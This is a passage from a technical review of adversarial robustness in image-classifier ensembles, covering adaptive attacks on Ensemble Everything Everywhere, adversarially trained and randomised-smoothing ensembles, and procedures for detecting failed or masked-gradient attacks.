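Fort and Lakshminarayanan's main results are for ResNet-152, a large network, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| CrossMax over the layers added | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
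| Three such models combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| Three, with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |
| Best RobustBench model at the time | – | 73.71% | – | 42.67% |

These figures would be remarkable if they were right, because the third row matches or beats the best robust models without adversarial training. But the CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so each has a standard error of about four percentage points. The advantage over the best model in the fourth row could therefore be due to chance.

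Noise complicates the CIFAR-100 comparison too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list the accuracy left after each of AutoAttack's two stages, and for the three combined models the final value is 37.32%, well below the headline figure of 48.16%. This is probably because AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified once a single draw of the noise produces an error, while the headline figure comes from rerunning the model on the attacked images with new noise. The second method is fairer to a randomised model, but it also raises a defence's score if the attack stops at images that were misclassified only because of a lucky draw.

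Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking. In a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean and attacked the new version directly. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that masking would have caused a much larger drop.

However, the new version kept both subtractions. In the example with margins of 3, 1 and 2, the lead would then be the average margin minus the smallest, which also stays the same when every margin falls equally. A plain mean without the subtractions kept 40.62%, but that version still had the noise, and the adversarial training may have given it some real robustness. A better check would be to make adversarial examples against the plain mean and try them on CrossMax, as Jordan did.

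### The adaptive attack

Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked the complete defence, including its noisy copies and layer classifiers, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). The figures here come from their corrected 2025 version.

"Evaluating the Robustness of the 'Ensemble Everything Everywhere' Defense" first looked for signs of gradient masking. The loss around an image was jagged, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The paper also used a test that plants an adversarial example near each image and checks whether the attack finds it. The attack succeeded in only 60% of cases.

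Their own attack uses a surrogate that replaces CrossMax with a mean. In the example, lowering all the margins by 0.9 lowers the average margin by 0.9, so the surrogate's loss rises as the attack makes progress. EOT can then average out much of the noise. The resulting images count as successes only if they fool the original defence.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% accuracy. Successively stronger adaptive attacks lowered this to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and finally 11.3%. When Jie Zhang and colleagues took the better of two attacks for each image, accuracy was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

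These results come from 100 images, so the true CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. Sampling error can't explain the drop from 61.8%, however.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the size of every perturbation and got inconsistent results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the inconsistency to a mistake in how the original code ran repeated rounds of PGD.

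Each round kept the image within 8/255 of a reference image, but from the second round on, the attack mistakenly used the previous round's altered image as the reference instead of the original. The perturbations therefore added up. Fort measured a maximum change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed changes of up to 160/255. One of the published attack's images had changed by 83/255, which made the noise easily visible.

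Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The code had checked each image against the wrong reference, and nobody compared the altered images with the originals before publication.

The correction raised the reported accuracy from near zero to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks score close to 0% at this limit, so the corrected figures suggest that the defence has some effect. They give much less support to the original claim, because the corrected attack still removed more than four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 accuracy that AutoAttack had left.

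Fort also objected to the choice of model. The evaluation had used a small demonstration version from a public notebook, while Fort's tests used a stronger model with classifiers on all 54 layers of ResNet-152. Under adaptive attacks that stayed within the limit, this model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort calls the figure preliminary and the robustness non-trivial. The accuracy would still have to more than double to match the best model on RobustBench, and a stronger attack could lower it.

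Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two altered images and chose a class for each from a short list. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same classes. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer a fair standard.

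We can't estimate how often this happens from two chosen images with a restricted set of answers. CIFAR images are also tiny, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. To defend a substantial part of the original figure with this argument, someone would have to show viewers a random sample of the successful attacks alongside the unaltered images.

### Do readable perturbations indicate robustness?

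Perturbations against this defence often look like the target class, whereas those against an ordinary network usually look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image, followed the gradient for 400 steps, and produced recognisable pictures of CIFAR-100 classes. In a photograph of a pear, the attack added an edge that split the pear into two apples. It made an elephant green and spiky when the target was "dinosaur".

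*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The idea has some support. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that robust models tend to have gradients people can interpret, and that training a model to have such gradients can make it more robust.

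But the pear and elephant examples allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit. They show where the gradient leads over a long distance, which doesn't rule out small perturbations that following it would miss. The adaptive attack found many of those.

The way the defence processes its input may also make the images readable, even if the classifier is not robust. Each value in the 4×4 copy summarises a block of about 8×8 pixels in the original, so a gradient step through that copy changes all the pixels in a block together. The attack therefore adds smooth patches as well as fine detail. Random shifts smooth the gradient further.

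*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) applied the same kind of processing to undefended models. Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, and adjusted an image until it scored as a good match for a text. Changing the pixels directly produced an image that looked like noise. Adding random shifts and noise during the search, and using three models at once, produced some structure. Also building the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224 produced a recognisable picture.

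The CLIP models were the same throughout and are easily fooled by small pixel changes, so the readability came from the search. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original paper had already reported a similar result, with readable images from seven standard ImageNet classifiers. In the defence, the processing is part of the model, so even a simple attack produces readable images.

Robust networks don't always produce recognisable images either. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. One network with 43% robust accuracy produced unrecognisable images. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable ones, and only for some classes, such as dogs and horses.

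Jie Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence, as another case where interpretable gradients did not mean robustness. ME-Net was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues weakened in 2020. Interpretable perturbations are therefore a reason to study a model more closely, but the model still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

### The models nobody has attacked

The independent evaluation didn't cover the larger models or those with adversarial training, which had the highest reported scores. The figures of 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100 therefore haven't been independently checked. These models probably have some real robustness, because adversarial training usually provides it. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained them on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, and earlier work found that this method can itself mask gradients.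 The models also use CrossMax and the same kind of noise as the version that failed.

No further adaptive evaluation of these models appears to have come out by December 2026. The same surrogate should work on them, since it needs only the logits of each layer's classifier. Combining three models roughly triples the computation for each gradient, which is a modest obstacle for a test on a few hundred images.

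## Ensembles whose robustness has held up

Adversarially trained ensembles have kept much of their robustness under strong attacks. Randomised smoothing gives other ensembles certified robustness. Both methods also make a single network more robust, and combining several networks sometimes adds a few percentage points.

### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

In 2018 Grefenstette and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The members were Wide ResNets, which are large image classifiers, and the attack used in training took seven steps. To separate the effect of ensembling from that of size, they also trained a single wider network with about as many weights as an ensemble of two. The last column of the table gives accuracy on adversarial examples made for two other, ordinarily trained networks.

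| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 38% | 2% | 22% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% | 81% |
| The same, about twice the size | 85% | 47% | 47% | 84% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | – | – | 47% | – |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87% | 52% | 52% | 85% |

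After 20 steps, the ordinary pair seemed far more robust than one ordinary network. After 500 steps, that advantage was gone, but the jointly trained pair still scored 52%.

Transferred examples reduced the ordinary pair's accuracy to 22%, well below the 38% left by the 20-step attack, even though that attack had access to the weights. This was already a sign that the pair was less robust than the 20-step result suggested. Direct attacks did much more damage to the jointly trained pair than transferred ones did, which is the expected pattern. Part of the difference between the pairs may come from the choice of source networks, since examples made for ordinary networks transfer best to other ordinary networks.

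The jointly trained pair scored five percentage points higher than both the larger single network and the separately trained pair. Four members did no better than two under a 20-step attack. Grefenstette and colleagues picked each model's checkpoint by its score on the test images under a short attack, which may make all the figures slightly too high.

Their PGD used Adam, an update rule that adapts the step size for each pixel. This mattered for the ordinary pair, which still scored 13% when they took 500 plain sign steps instead.

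### Did the softmax hide the gradient?

Grefenstette and colleagues worried that the softmax inside each member might have saturated and protected the ensemble from PGD. To test this on the version with four jointly trained members, they ran the attack on the average of the members' margin losses, which involve no softmax, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at around 100 steps. The ensemble's accuracy was then 49.7%, slightly below its 52% under the 20-step attack.

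They then changed the ensemble to average the same members' logits instead of their probabilities. Its accuracy was 48.7% under attack, and its accuracy on clean images was 86.4%, compared with 87.6% for the original. The new version has no softmax that could saturate, and the attack differentiated exactly the function that made the predictions. If saturation had been masking most of the ensemble's weaknesses, accuracy under attack should have fallen by much more than one point.

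The check doesn't rule out other kinds of gradient masking. Both tests used PGD, so a loss surface that hinders PGD could have affected both. The mean-logit ensemble is also a different classifier, so its 48.7% doesn't bound the original's accuracy. Grefenstette and colleagues conclude only that the true figure is unlikely to be much lower if their attack was close to optimal. They didn't use a gradient-free search, and AutoAttack didn't exist yet. On the Mądry group's adversarially trained network, AutoAttack later gave an accuracy less than two points below that from 20-step PGD, so a similarly small drop seems more likely here than a large one.

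They also tried clipping each member's loss, much as the capped margin loss does. This weakened the attack, so capping the loss doesn't help against every ensemble.

The individual members did surprisingly poorly, scoring between 23.7% and 43.9% when attacked one at a time and between 49.0% and 79.1% on clean images. The ensemble beat its best member on both measures. Joint training on averaged probabilities could produce this pattern, because a member that gives the correct class little probability receives only a small gradient. Weak members can then stay weak on some images while other members handle them.

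### Newer adversarially trained ensembles

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, also attack the averaged probabilities during training, but update each member using its own loss. Their method, CEAT, gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. In an ensemble of A, B and C, if B classifies an image correctly and C does not, A's prediction will often determine the ensemble's.

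Let $h_B$ and $h_C$ be the probabilities that B and C give the correct class of an attacked image $\tilde x$. When training A, CEAT adds a penalty proportional to

$$e^{\mu|h_B-h_C|}\,\left|f_A(\tilde x)-f_A(x)\right|^2$$

The second factor measures how much the attack changed A's output. With $\mu=5$, an image counts about 55 times as much when B gives it 0.9 and C gives it 0.1 as when they agree. A similar penalty on clean images keeps ordinary accuracy from falling.

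Li and colleagues compared ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The other methods in this table also used adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
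| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The ensemble of Pang and colleagues had fallen to 0% accuracy at a third of this limit without adversarial training, but the same diversity method kept 36.05% when adversarial training was added, which suggests that adversarial training supplies most of the robustness. The rest of the table also supports this. Even without its extra penalties, the CEAT ensemble scored 56.36% under PGD, more than any competing method.

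The contribution of CEAT's own idea is harder to determine, because Li and colleagues tested its components only against PGD and a similar attack. CEAT's accuracy was 7.5 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Raising $\mu$ also improved accuracy under the two weaker attacks but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack, so some of the gain measured with PGD may be gradient masking. Adding a fourth member, or using three networks of different depths, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to about 53%.

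A weak member can reduce an ensemble's robustness more when the members don't vote. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that use several vision encoders to turn each image into numbers, then answer questions about the image or write captions. The weakest encoder limited the robustness of the whole system, even under stronger attacks. This is probably because the encoders feed a shared language model, and nothing caps the influence of a fooled encoder.

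### Ensembles on the leaderboard

Single networks hold the first five places on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and the first two on its CIFAR-100 list. RobustBench lists only three of the 98 robust models on CIFAR-10 as ensembles. The table shows those three, the two best ensembles on CIFAR-100, and the leading single network on each list.

| Model | Dataset | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
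|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| Three networks, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 71 | 86.04% | 51.56% |
| Best single network | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 3 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 6 | 85.21% | 38.72% |

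MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, both by Bai and colleagues, mix an accurate network with an adversarially trained one, which supplies the robustness. Their clean accuracy is higher than the 94.78% of the ordinary network that the CIFAR-10 list includes for comparison, but their robust accuracy is a few points below the leader's.

*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as the standard test but also invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks. MixedNUTS's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 70.08% under AutoAttack to 69.71% under an adaptive attack designed by its inventors.

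The lists can't show whether joint training would improve on the best single networks, because no entry combines several of the strongest networks. The top entry used 300 million extra synthetic images for training, so training two or more networks together this way would take a lot of compute.

### Randomised smoothing as a vote

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that returns the original's most common answer on noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can alter the image without changing the new classifier's answer.

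The formula given earlier for the certified radius used the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, and the probability $p_A$ that a noisy copy gets the winning class. The full version also uses the runner-up's probability, $p_B$:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.8$ and $p_B=0.1$, then $R = 0.125 \times (0.84+1.28) = 0.27$. An evaluator who has estimated only $p_A$ can assume the worst, that the runner-up gets all the remaining 0.2, and the radius drops to 0.21. With that assumption the formula reduces to the earlier one, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

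The proof asks which original classifier would be easiest to turn, given that it labels a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies correctly. With two classes, the answer is one whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's move. If the attacker moves the image a distance $d$, this worst classifier still labels a share

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the copies correctly. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.977$, that share falls to 84% at a distance of 0.25 and to 50% at 0.5, where the vote could change. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well.

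The proof makes no assumption about the original classifier, which can be an ensemble or even random. The proof also doesn't depend on any attack, so masked gradients can't inflate the result.

In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p_A$. Their method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large, and it abstains if the lower limit is not above a half. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the method can certify a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$.

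An attacker can still make the classifier abstain inside the certified radius, because the certificate only rules out a wrong winner. Just inside that radius, the vote may be almost tied, and a classifier that uses a limited number of copies will then often abstain.

### Why an ensemble can enlarge the radius

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains why an ensemble answers more consistently under noise and so has a larger $p_A$. The argument uses the margin by which the winning class leads. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is roughly normal over the noisy copies, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then $p_A=\Phi(m/s)$, and the certified radius is $\sigma m/s$.

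Averaging the logits of $k$ similar members leaves $m$ about the same but multiplies the variance $s^2$ by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the members' responses to the noise. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, $s$ falls by 26% and the radius grows by 35%. More members can't increase it by more than 41%, because they share half the variance. If the average answer is wrong, a steadier ensemble is only more consistently wrong.

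Horváth and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-110 networks and noise of 0.5. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Training of the members | Radius 0.5, one network | Radius 0.5, ten networks | Radius 1.0, one network | Radius 1.0, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
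| On noisy images | 42.2% | 49.8% | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| For consistent answers under noise | 48.8% | 49.4% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Adversarial, under noise | 46.0% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 38.8% |

The ensemble helped most when its members had only the simplest training. Better training already makes a single network's answers steadier, so averaging has less to improve. At a radius of 0.5, training a single network better gained almost as much as averaging ten simply trained networks.

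Running ten networks on 100,000 copies takes a lot of computation. Horváth and colleagues reduce it by running a few members first and skipping the rest if those few agree. They also stop drawing copies once the result at the chosen radius is clear. Together these changes made certification up to 67 times faster for an ensemble of ten.

### CEAR's certified accuracy

*CEAR* combines smoothing with several defences that have failed on their own. Its ensemble has five members, and the method builds and uses it as follows:

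1. Train teacher networks on clean images, using softmax temperatures from 2 to 6 to produce softer labels.
2. Train one student per temperature on noisy images with those labels. The full version also varies the amount of noise, by up to half the chosen level in either direction.
3. For predictions, add weak noise to the image, a way of hiding the logits that Liang and Samavi had used before.
4. Combine the students' probabilities, either by a weighted average or by their geometric median.

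The weighted average gives more weight to students with higher certified accuracy on separate images. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the students' probability vectors, so a minority of extreme outputs can't move it far. With two classes and an odd number of students, it picks the same class as a majority vote.

To certify its robustness, CEAR treats the whole ensemble as the original classifier in Cohen's theorem. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks.

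| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single smoothed network | 76% | 59% | 37% | 22% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 61% | 46% | 30% |
| CEAR, equal noise, geometric median | 79% | 65% | 51% | 31% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted average | 76% | 63% | 49% | 36% |

The version without varied training noise achieves the best result at a radius of 0.5, 51% compared with 37% for the single network. The full method with the weighted average reaches 49%. SWEEN alone accounts for nine of the 14 points gained over the single network. The voting rule also matters, since the same equal-noise members certify only 44% by majority vote.

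The single network in this comparison is a weak baseline. Horváth and colleagues trained one network with the same architecture, ResNet-110, to give consistent answers under noise. At the same noise level of 0.25, it certified 46.4% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 36% at best for CEAR.

At least one figure in CEAR's results must also be wrong. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. That is impossible, because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

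### What the attacks on CEAR add

*CEAR* also reports attacks with AutoAttack's three gradient-based methods. The attacks on the ensembles targeted one member at a time, and the table shows how often the resulting images succeeded across the ensemble. The attack on the single network used that network's own gradient. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance an image can move.

| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, $\ell_2$ limit 0.35 | Attack success, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.03 |
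|---|---|---|
| Single smoothed network | 33.18% | 96.56% |
| SWEEN | 45.29% | 60.10% |
| CEAR, equal noise, geometric median | 19.9% | 48.31% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted average | 16.79% | 46.00% |

The drop from 96.56% to 46.00% comes from comparing a direct attack on one network with examples that had to transfer between five, so it doesn't show that CEAR is twice as robust. Someone with all the weights would attack the five networks together, and such attacks have often succeeded where transfer was low. The tests also left out the gradient-free Square Attack, even though CEAR is designed to obscure its gradients.

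The certificates and the attacks may apply to different classifiers. The success rates must count only images that the classifier first got right, because 96.56% is more than the single network's clean accuracy of 75%. SWEEN's clean accuracy was 80.2%, so the $\ell_2$ attack left it with an accuracy of about 44%. Yet SWEEN had certified 46% of images at the larger radius of 0.5, and no attack within that radius can change a validly certified prediction. Sampling error could explain so small a gap, but the attacks may instead have targeted ordinary predictions with weak noise, whereas the certificates apply to a vote over many copies of each image with strong noise.

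The $\ell_\infty$ attacks also allow much larger changes than most of the certificates cover. Changing every colour value by 0.03 moves an image an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.66, while a certified radius of 0.5 covers such changes only up to 0.009 per value, about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. With noise of 1.0, CEAR's weighted version certifies 10% of images at a radius of 1.75, which covers the whole $\ell_\infty$ test, but it classifies only 47% correctly at a radius of zero. The weighted version kept about 44% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. For most of the images it still classified correctly, the only evidence of robustness is that examples made for one member at a time did not fool the ensemble.

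## Tests that separate a robust ensemble from a failed attack

Only a certificate can prove that an ensemble is robust, but several tests can show that an attack on it has failed. Some check for results that a working attack couldn't produce. Others involve planting an adversarial example for the attack to find, or monitoring the attack while it runs. An attack can pass all of these tests and still miss adversarial examples.

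### Results that should raise suspicion

The 2019 guide to evaluation by Carlini and colleagues lists several signs that an attack has failed, including accuracy that stays above chance when the perturbation limit is large enough to turn every image plain grey. This sign showed that the attack on the error-correcting-code ensemble had failed. The test also works for randomised models, because their answers to a grey image don't depend on what the original showed.

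The guide recommends plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit, raising the limit until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy should never rise as the limit grows, since a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. But an attack can succeed at a large limit and still miss adversarial examples at a small one, where they are rarer. This happened when PGD was used against the ensemble of Pang and colleagues.

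Another sign of a failed attack is a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks. The evaluator has to compare them image by image, because average accuracy can hide the difference. If a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack each reduce accuracy to 50%, they may have fooled different images, and together they could reduce it to 0%.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared a gradient-free attack with white-box attacks on classifiers that label an image by its similarity to the training images. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at random and comparing the losses. It beat the white-box attacks on only one family, Laplacian random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with many randomly chosen functions of the image.

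Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the very high frequencies of some of these functions. A rapidly oscillating function has a steep slope at most points but changes the output little over a longer distance, so it can dominate the gradient without helping an attacker. They found no sign of masking in the other models, but all their attacks used cross-entropy, and testing a second loss would have made that finding more convincing.

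Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses. They may need more than 100,000 queries per image, and randomised models often defeat them, as the random ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues did. Transferred examples can fail simply because the substitute model is too different from the target, so the guide suggests using the most similar undefended model available.

A third sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. A single-step attack is an iterative attack with one large step, so a well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, its step size may be wrong, or the gradient may change direction so quickly that later steps undo earlier ones. The fast gradient sign method beat PGD in three of the four tests by Carbone and colleagues. This comparison doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, because both attacks then fail equally.

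Finally, accuracy may keep falling as the attack takes more steps. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that accuracy stays the same. When perturbations are limited to 8/255, they expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. But accuracy also levels off when an attack gets stuck, and it stays flat from the start if the gradient is zero.

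### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the original attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points around the image, slightly inside the limit, and one point at a corner of the allowed range, where every colour value has changed by the full limit.
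2. Run the image and all these points through the network up to its last hidden layer.
3. Train a new two-class output layer that separates the corner point from the image and its 999 neighbours. Skip the image if this proves impossible.
4. Move the decision boundary close to the corner point, and scale the new logits to the same range as the old ones.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network.

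The corner point is now an adversarial example by construction. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try 400 random points per image. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack works.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen CIFAR-10 defences failed the test. Stronger attacks have since lowered the measured robustness of all thirteen. In one failed evaluation, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation layers keep adjusting during the attack, which changed the model. Freezing those layers and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

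One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the planted-example test was for EMPIR, the ensemble of networks with different numerical precision. The attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack pushed it away from the wrong label and sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this error because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other case, the test was too easy, and random points succeeded on more than 75% of images.

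An attack that fails the test may still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did. A low score means the attack misses adversarial examples, so a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

The distance between the decision boundary and the planted point controls how hard the test is. For one defence, accuracy was 32.32% under ordinary PGD, 8.16% under self-tuning PGD and 0.71% under FAB. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted point, the first two attacks succeeded less often, but FAB still succeeded every time. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the result with random search.

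The test of Verma and Swami's ensemble used several trained two-class outputs to match the ensemble's structure. The same approach should work for a mean-probability ensemble, with a new output layer and a softmax for each member. The tester would have to match each member's original range of logits separately. Otherwise the test could remove the saturation and the differences in confidence that made the real attack fail.

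### Monitoring the attack as it runs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults in the attack's own record. They define six warnings and suggest a fix for each:

| Warning | When it appears | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty component |
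| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the surrogate but not the real model | Improve the surrogate or the loss |
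| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image freely | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two warnings on a few images before the full attack and the next three afterwards, then uses the last if the attack still fails and the other five don't explain why. Silent success was common because the versions of PGD in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image instead of the best one.

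When Pang and colleagues' ensemble was evaluated, the attack's search was incomplete for every image. When Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 100, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues had needed a second kind of attack to reach 0%, probably because they limited the perturbation to 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 that Pintor and colleagues give for their CIFAR-10 tests.

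The same experiments show why an evaluator should try more than one loss. When self-tuning PGD attacked defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the rescaled margin loss. When it attacked a defence that also rejects suspicious images, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the rescaled margin loss.

Pintor and colleagues caution that a model may still be vulnerable when no warning appears. With a mean-probability ensemble, an attack could get stuck on a member it has already fooled without triggering a warning. Suppose member A still has a margin of 20 and the attack has pushed member B's margin down to −5. The gradient isn't zero, because B still contributes to it, and the loss changes smoothly. The cross-entropy is 0.686, and pushing B further can raise it by less than 1%, to about 0.693. The attack therefore appears to have converged, even though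 it has made no progress on A. To notice the problem, the evaluator has to track each member's margin separately.

### An evaluation procedure for mean-probability ensembles

The following order starts with the cheapest checks and helps to identify what was obstructing the attack.

1. **Inspect each member.** Record its margins and the size of its gradient on a few hundred images, and count the probabilities that the computer has rounded to exactly 0 or 1. Make sure that the normalisation layers are frozen and that the attack receives the correct labels.
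2. **Use stable arithmetic.** Compute the averaged probability with logarithms, as described earlier, and repeat the original attack. If accuracy falls, rounding errors had protected the ensemble.
3. **Attack the members' logits jointly.** Use the joint attack described earlier, first with the members' capped margin losses and then with averaged logits. Target each wrong class in turn, and test the real ensemble after each step.
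4. **Remove the combination rule.** Build a surrogate that averages logits and leaves out any extra component, such as a front end. Run a full attack suite on the surrogate, then test the images on the real ensemble. If the attack also fails on the surrogate, find out why before going on.
5. **Average over any randomness.** First fix the random draws and confirm that the attack works. Then restore the randomness and increase the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. Average the probabilities before computing the loss, and test the finished images with new draws.
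6. **Add restarts and a different kind of attack.** Use at least ten random starting points and double the number of steps. Then try a boundary-following attack, which needs only the predicted class, and a plain random search. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.
7. **Check the perturbation limit in separate code.** Load the saved images and the originals, measure the largest change to any colour value, and classify the images with the defender's own code. This would have caught the error in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

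If accuracy is still high, the planted-example test can show whether the final attack is strong enough for the result to mean much.

When the evaluator can't tell which component is hiding the gradient, they can attack the surrogate described in *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021). It combines the trained network with several copies, each with 1% to 4% of its weights or neurons altered. Attacking them together raised the success rate of standard attacks by up to 45 percentage points without further training. At the smallest perturbation limits, it sometimes worked no better than attacking the original network alone.

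### The limits of fixed attack suites

A suite such as AutoAttack can automate much of step 6, and its rescaled loss avoids some of the problems in step 2. But it doesn't examine the defence's code to decide which component to replace. Pintor and colleagues tested a network with a very jagged loss surface. Self-tuning PGD reduced its accuracy to 35% with one loss function and 28% with another, while an attack that averaged over 2,000 nearby points at each step reduced it to 9%.

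*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool with more than 50 attacks that screens models for masked gradients before running the compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did have masked gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool misses. The tool's quick robustness score ranks models much as AutoAttack does, so it may be wrong about the same models.

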